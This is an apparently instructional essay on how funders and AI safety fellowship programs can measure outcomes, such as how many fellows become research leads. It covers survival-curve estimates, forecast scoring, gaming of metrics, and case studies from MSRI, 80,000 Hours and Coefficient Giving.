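Tracking more indicators makes it harder to miss something but produces more false alarms. With 20 unrelated indicators, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change even if nothing has changed. A single indicator, however, will miss some fellows, such as those whose employers don't publish. Three or four indicators is a reasonable compromise.

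The rise from 9 papers to 12 could easily be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 27.

The program can usually spot a poor indicator within a cohort or two, because nearly every fellow has it or nearly none does. A sudden jump in the year someone reworded the question also suggests the indicator is unreliable. The program can give such an indicator less weight, but should keep recording it so that old and new cohorts remain comparable.

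### Step 3: Look up every fellow

A survey is quick, but its bias towards successful fellows could matter a lot. If 28 of the 40 fellows in cohort A replied, including all four research leads, the share of leads would appear to be 14% instead of 10%.

The program should start from a list of everyone who took part and search for their papers, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and grants. At 20 minutes each, 120 fellows would take 40 hours. For each fellow, it should note the date of the latest information, or write "not found" if there is none. Public records rarely show who chose a research direction, so someone has to email the fellows who might qualify as research leads, and ideally a colleague of each.

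The Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) is a good model. It gives fellowships of one or two semesters to mathematicians who have recently finished a PhD, and it has surveyed its former fellows three times, covering every cohort since 2004. McClain's *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023* describes the latest survey, which went to all 220 fellows from seven years.

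Emails to 34 of the fellows bounced. The evaluators searched the web, found new addresses for 32, and got 24 replies. They then searched for 66 fellows who had ignored two reminders and got another 12 replies. In total, 154 fellows answered, or 70%. Without the searches, the response rate would have been 54%.

The survey took an average of seven minutes, partly because MSRI linked the answers to its own records and didn't ask for what it already knew. McClain also classifies the current institutions of nearly all 220 fellows, including those who didn't reply, and gives most results by cohort. Older cohorts have more papers and more tenured or tenure-track jobs, as expected. But the survey had no question about tenure, so the evaluators had to infer it from job titles, and they plan to ask directly next time. AI safety programs could make the same mistake with titles like "research lead",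 since someone with that title may not choose the research direction.

To find errors, a second person can look up 20 of the fellows again without seeing the first set of results.

### Step 4: Compare cohorts at the same age

The invented program has eight research leads so far. The table shows how many each cohort had at each age.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
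| Cohort A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cohort B | 1 | 3 | Too early |
| Cohort C | 1 | Too early | Too early |

A survival curve uses data from all three cohorts to estimate the share of fellows who become research leads within three years. Medical researchers use these curves to estimate how long patients live, and here "surviving" means not yet being a research lead. Dividing eight leads by 120 fellows gives 6.7%, which is too low because 80 of the fellows have had less than three years to become leads. Using only cohort A gives 10% but ignores the data on the other two cohorts.

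| Year | Fellows not yet leading at its start | New leads | Share who became leads that year | Estimated share leading by its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 79 | 3 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 39 | 3 | 7.7% | 12.7% |

All 120 fellows have completed a first year. The second row has only 79, because cohort C hasn't had a second year and one fellow in cohort B was already leading. The last column comes from multiplying the chances of not becoming a lead in each year:

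S(3) = (1 − 2/120) × (1 − 3/79) × (1 − 3/39) = 0.873

An estimated 12.7% of fellows are leading after three years. This assumes that cohorts B and C will do as well in their third year as cohort A did. If the job market gets worse, they won't, and the estimate will be too high. The error will be visible once cohort B finishes its third year.

If the program can't trace a fellow, it removes them from the table as of the date it last had information about them. This works only if untraceable fellows are as likely to become leads as everyone else. They are probably less likely, since research leads tend to be easy to find, so the program should also calculate the result with every untraceable fellow counted as a non-lead. Fellows who have left the field must stay in the table, because dropping them would make the program look better when it loses people. If ten members of cohort A had left before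 their third year, dropping them would raise the final estimate from 12.7% to 15.2%.

Even with a perfect table, the estimates are imprecise because the numbers are small. Cohort A has 4 leads among 40 fellows. A cohort that size would have four or more leads only 2.5% of the time if the program's true rate were 2.8%, and four or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 23.7%. These rates are the limits of the exact 95% interval, so the result is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 24%. The survival estimate of 12.7% uses more data, but its interval still runs from about 6% to 25%.

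Year-to-year changes are therefore very weak evidence of a change in program quality. A program with a true rate of 10% would have one lead or none in about one cohort in 12, and seven or more in about one cohort in ten. After two years, cohort A had one lead and cohort B has three, which a program might describe as tripling its success. If the cohorts were equally good, four leads would split at least that unevenly by chance about 62% of the time. To measure a 10% rate to within three percentage points, a program would need about 385 fellows, or nearly ten cohorts of this size.

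### Step 5: Write a dated forecast

Cohort C has one lead and 39 other fellows. At the rates in the table, about 4.4 of the others will become leads over the next two years, for a total of about five. Its mentors forecast nine, but cohort A's mentors forecast seven and the actual number was four. If cohort C's mentors are overestimating by the same proportion, their forecast also implies about five leads.

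The program could then forecast that cohort C will have five research leads by the end of its third year, with an 80% chance that the number is between two and nine. The range must be wide because the true rate is uncertain and one cohort's results also depend on luck. Over many forecasts, about four in five results should fall inside their ranges. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow.

Forecasts for year 5 are harder, because no cohort has reached year 4. If cohort A's fellows keep becoming leads at 7.7% a year, the cohort will have about nine by the deadline, or about seven if the rate halves. The three cohorts' records can't show which figure is right, so the forecast should give both, with the assumption behind each.

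### Step 6: Decide

The funder needs to know what it would pay for a research lead who wouldn't otherwise have become one. Suppose it would pay up to $1 million, and guesses that half of the program's leads would have become leads anyway. Then only two of Cohort A's four leads are due to the program, at $1.2 million each, which is over the limit. By year 5 the cohort should have seven to nine leads, which would lower the cost of each lead due to the program to between $530,000 and $690,000. The funder in this example should renew the program at its present size.

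That conclusion depends heavily on the guess of one half and on a small sample. With the exact interval for cohort A, the cost per additional lead by year 3 could be anywhere from about $500,000 to $4.3 million. One more cohort wouldn't narrow that range much. If no plausible result this year could have changed the decision, the funder can make next year's review shorter.

| Decision | What should be enough to justify it | How a mistake shows |
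|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same size | The forecast cost is within the funder's limit | Later cohorts keep falling short of their forecasts |
| Change one part | Many fellows have the same problem, such as never choosing a question | The next cohorts have the problem too |
| Expand | Fellows who barely got in do nearly as well as the others | The additional fellows do worse |
| End | Several cohorts have cost too much, or good mentors have left | Alumni do better than forecast, if anyone is still checking |

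A mistaken renewal is expensive, but the funder can see the mistake. A funder that ends a good program may never learn that it was good, because there are no new cohorts to observe and the staff who kept the records have moved on. Funders should therefore keep following the alumni of programs they stop funding. They should also be slower to end a program than to refuse an expansion, since mentors and staff who leave are hard to get back.

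### Step 7: Score old forecasts and reweight the indicators

Cohort A has reached year 3, so the program can check its forecasts for that cohort. At month 3, mentors gave ten fellows a 40% chance of becoming leads by year 3 and the other 30 a 10% chance. Three of the ten and one of the 30 became leads. At month 12, the program also made a forecast based only on first-author papers, giving the 16 fellows who had one a 25% chance and the other 24 a 5% chance. Two fellows in each group became leads. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

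| Forecast for cohort A | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mentors | 0.083 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 |
| First-author papers | 0.097 |

The mentors' forecasts scored best, and the forecasts based on papers scored worse than one that used no information about the fellows. But if one lead had come from the mentors' low group instead of their high group, their score would have been 0.098, the worst of the three. The mentors may also look too optimistic only because of bad luck. If their probabilities were exactly right, mentors who expected seven leads would see four or fewer about 13% of the time.

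The program should therefore pool scores across cohorts rather than drop an indicator after one bad cohort, which would mostly be a reaction to noise. It should also change the weights slowly. For example, if mentors' forecasts count for half of the combined forecast this year, they might count for 60% next year.

### When a few fellows matter more than the rest

Counting research leads treats them all as equal, though one may supervise two people and another may run a laboratory of 30. MATS staff wrote in 2023 that one to five of the 60 fellows in that summer's cohort could plausibly account for most of its impact. If so, the number of leads could double without adding much value, or stay the same while the program became far more valuable.

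One person can greatly distort a cohort's total. MSRI fellows from 2016–17 reported $29.2 million in later funding, while the next cohort reported $3.8 million. But a single award accounted for $22 million of the older cohort's total. Without it, the older cohort raised less than twice as much as the next one, and it had had an extra year to apply.

Exceptional fellows are rare enough that a whole cohort may have none by chance. If one fellow in 60 is exceptional, a cohort of 40 will have none about half the time. Anyone reporting a total should give it with and without the largest case.

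A reviewer could instead choose the three strongest fellows from each cohort, read their work closely, and ask both colleagues and critics how much it matters. This can reveal a contribution that no count would detect. But almost any group of 40 able people will contain three impressive stories, and the reviewer may credit the program with all of them. Reading three randomly chosen cases as well would show what an ordinary result looks like.

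The count is better for judging whether a program reliably produces leads, and close reading for judging how much those leads matter. One remarkable fellow should affect the renewal decision only if good evidence shows that the program helped them develop.

### How 80,000 Hours replaced its points

80,000 Hours has tried both approaches. It began by counting "significant plan changes". According to its *New definition of a significant plan change*, someone counted if they said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The measure therefore relied on people's intentions and their own opinion of what had influenced them.

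80,000 Hours weighted plan changes by estimated impact because some were clearly worth more than others. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives 453 changes by the end of 2015, worth 606.6 after weighting. For 2017, 80,000 Hours set a target of tripling the year's points, while also trying to produce more of the larger changes, which scored 10. But larger changes took one to three years to produce, and the points understated their value. The projects it had planned were better suited to small changes, and it dropped the target halfway through the year.

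80,000 Hours then added scores of 100 and 1,000. *80,000 Hours annual review released* reports that the yearly total on the new scale doubled from roughly 1,200 points in 2016 to 2,400 in 2017. One person with a score of 1,000 accounted for most of the rise. In 2018 nobody new got that score and the total fell, but excluding the 1,000-point case, it grew by 31%. The fall was not surprising, because 80,000 Hours (2019) had estimated only a 25–50% chance of another such case.

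By then it had recorded 2,140 positive changes. Just 21 of them scored 100 or more, and those 21 accounted for nearly half of all the points. The organisation thought even this understated how much the best cases mattered.

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top cases in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for it than the organisation had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' effect on the recorded changes by a factor of two. The organisation had taken too much credit for careers that hadn't themselves gone wrong, especially where people already had ties to the effective altruism community, which often helps people change careers.

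When 80,000 Hours reviewed its records, five cases that had scored 100 or more didn't meet its new standard. It also found that scores had been inconsistent, and that many donors, and often its own staff, hadn't found the points useful.

80,000 Hours spent about one person's full working time in 2019 building two systems to replace its old way of measuring career changes. The first counts a wide range of changes using fixed criteria, which makes scoring quicker and more consistent. Under the second, 80,000 Hours examines in depth the few changes that account for most of the expected value, and no longer takes people's word that it changed their careers. In its 2020 review, it reported 188 changes under the first system. Under the second, it added 12 and removed one older case that no longer qualified.

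The new systems have problems too. 80,000 Hours says that rating the top cases takes many judgement calls, the criteria-based count still lags, and nobody knows how well the count tracks the top cases. A fellowship can still copy the test that exposed the original problem. Someone from outside should choose the few cases that matter most to the fellowship's reputation and ask those fellows, in detail, what would have happened without the program.

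### When money depends on the indicator

80,000 Hours set its own target for 2017, and nobody seems to have been gaming it. The pressure to game an indicator is stronger when a funder pays for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a number influences decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

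Suppose a funder pays the invented program $20,000 for every fellow who supervises someone by month 36. In cohort A, eight fellows supervised others or could hire, and four of them were research leads. The program now finds each fellow a newcomer to mentor for a month, and the number who supervise or can hire rises to 30. The program can report this increase truthfully, but if there are still four leads, the share of these fellows who lead has fallen from 50% to 13%.

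Not tying payment to the indicators helps, but programs will still try to improve any number they think decides their renewal. Rotating the measures reduces the reward for improving only one. The funder could collect every indicator each year, so that it can still compare cohorts, and draw lots to decide which to examine closely.

Outside audits help if the auditor chooses the cases. If a program claims 40 successes and eight of the claims are wrong, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If only two are wrong, the chance is 44%. So a small audit will usually catch widespread exaggeration but can easily miss an occasional mistake.

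An auditor should also read the survey questions behind the numbers. MSRI asked fellows for anything that "may help us make our case to the NSF", the US agency it has presented its evaluations to. Fellows who liked the program knew what kind of answer would be useful. According to the executive summary, 87% of respondents also found the fellowship crucial in getting a new or better job. In the detailed results, 53.9% said it had helped significantly or a great deal, and 13% said it had not helped at all. The 87% appears to include everyone who thought it had helped even a little.

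### What Coefficient Giving asks for

Coefficient Giving asks for much less in its published calls than the seven steps would produce. Its call *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, issued under its old name, Open Philanthropy, covers AI safety fellowships and gives MATS as an example. The application form has questions about the applicant, the organisation and the planned activities. The call doesn't name any outcome that a program must measure, though grantmakers may ask for more when considering an application.

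Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also covered fellowships. It lists six considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but in the first stage applications are judged mainly on track record, strategic judgement and whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The funder considers renewal once it has more evidence of success, but it doesn't specify what would count.

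The funder uses a more explicit measure in a different program, which supports careers in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations. The funder judged many of the career-advising and fellowship programs by how many people they could move into high-impact careers for a given budget. Applicants tracked outcomes in very different ways, and the funder is considering an internal project to set clearer standards. Even with a shared standard, counting career moves would provide little evidence about leadership.

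The same post includes a forecast that failed. The team had given a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. Publishing the error gave applicants and other funders a reason to expect more demand next time.

Coefficient Giving has also asked people who already do, or seem likely to do, important work what most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes these surveys, which the funder ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents listed at least one program the funder was supporting among their top four influences. Only six of 329 named MATS, but it had been running for less than two years.

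These surveys focus on the kind of people a funder most wants to produce, so they are a useful check on what programs report about themselves. But like other studies of successful people, they can't show what share of fellows succeed. The funder also chose whom to survey, and may have favoured people from programs and networks it already knew.

One reason to keep reviews short is that the team that funds this work is small. Its 11 staff gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per person, so they can't look up every fellow themselves. Programs or outside evaluators will have to do most of the reviewing, with the funder checking a sample.

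### Annual grants, longer grants and late follow-up

| Terms | What speaks for them | What speaks against them |
|---|---|---|
| A new grant every year | The funder can react quickly if a program gets worse | Staff spend time on applications and can't promise mentors a place next year |
| A three-year grant with a review at month 18 | Staff and mentors can plan, and the first cohort has had time to publish independently | A poor program may run for longer |
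| Reserved money for follow-up at years 3, 5 and 8 | Someone finds out who became a research lead | The answer comes too late for most decisions about that cohort |

Annual grants make the most sense for a new program, because a funder may learn a lot in one year about whether it can recruit mentors and run smoothly. For an established program, another year adds one more cohort, and hardly any of its fellows will be research leads yet, so the funder loses little information by making a longer grant. The funder can limit the risk of a longer grant by agreeing in advance what would end it early, such as the program losing half its mentors.

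Reserving money for follow-up is useful with either kind of grant, and especially important when grants are short. According to *Request for Proposals, Effective Careers*, most grants under Coefficient Giving's careers call last one or two years and are not renewable by default. A program on those terms could run out of money before any of its fellows becomes a research lead. A funder can address this by paying for long-term follow-up. For example, one grant from the same call funds an effort to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places early-career economists in governments of low- and middle-income countries.

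In the invented program, 1% of a cohort's cost is $24,000. At $100 an hour, that would buy 240 hours of work, or two hours per fellow at each of the three follow-ups. An outside evaluator should hold the money and a copy of the records, so that the follow-up still happens if the program closes.
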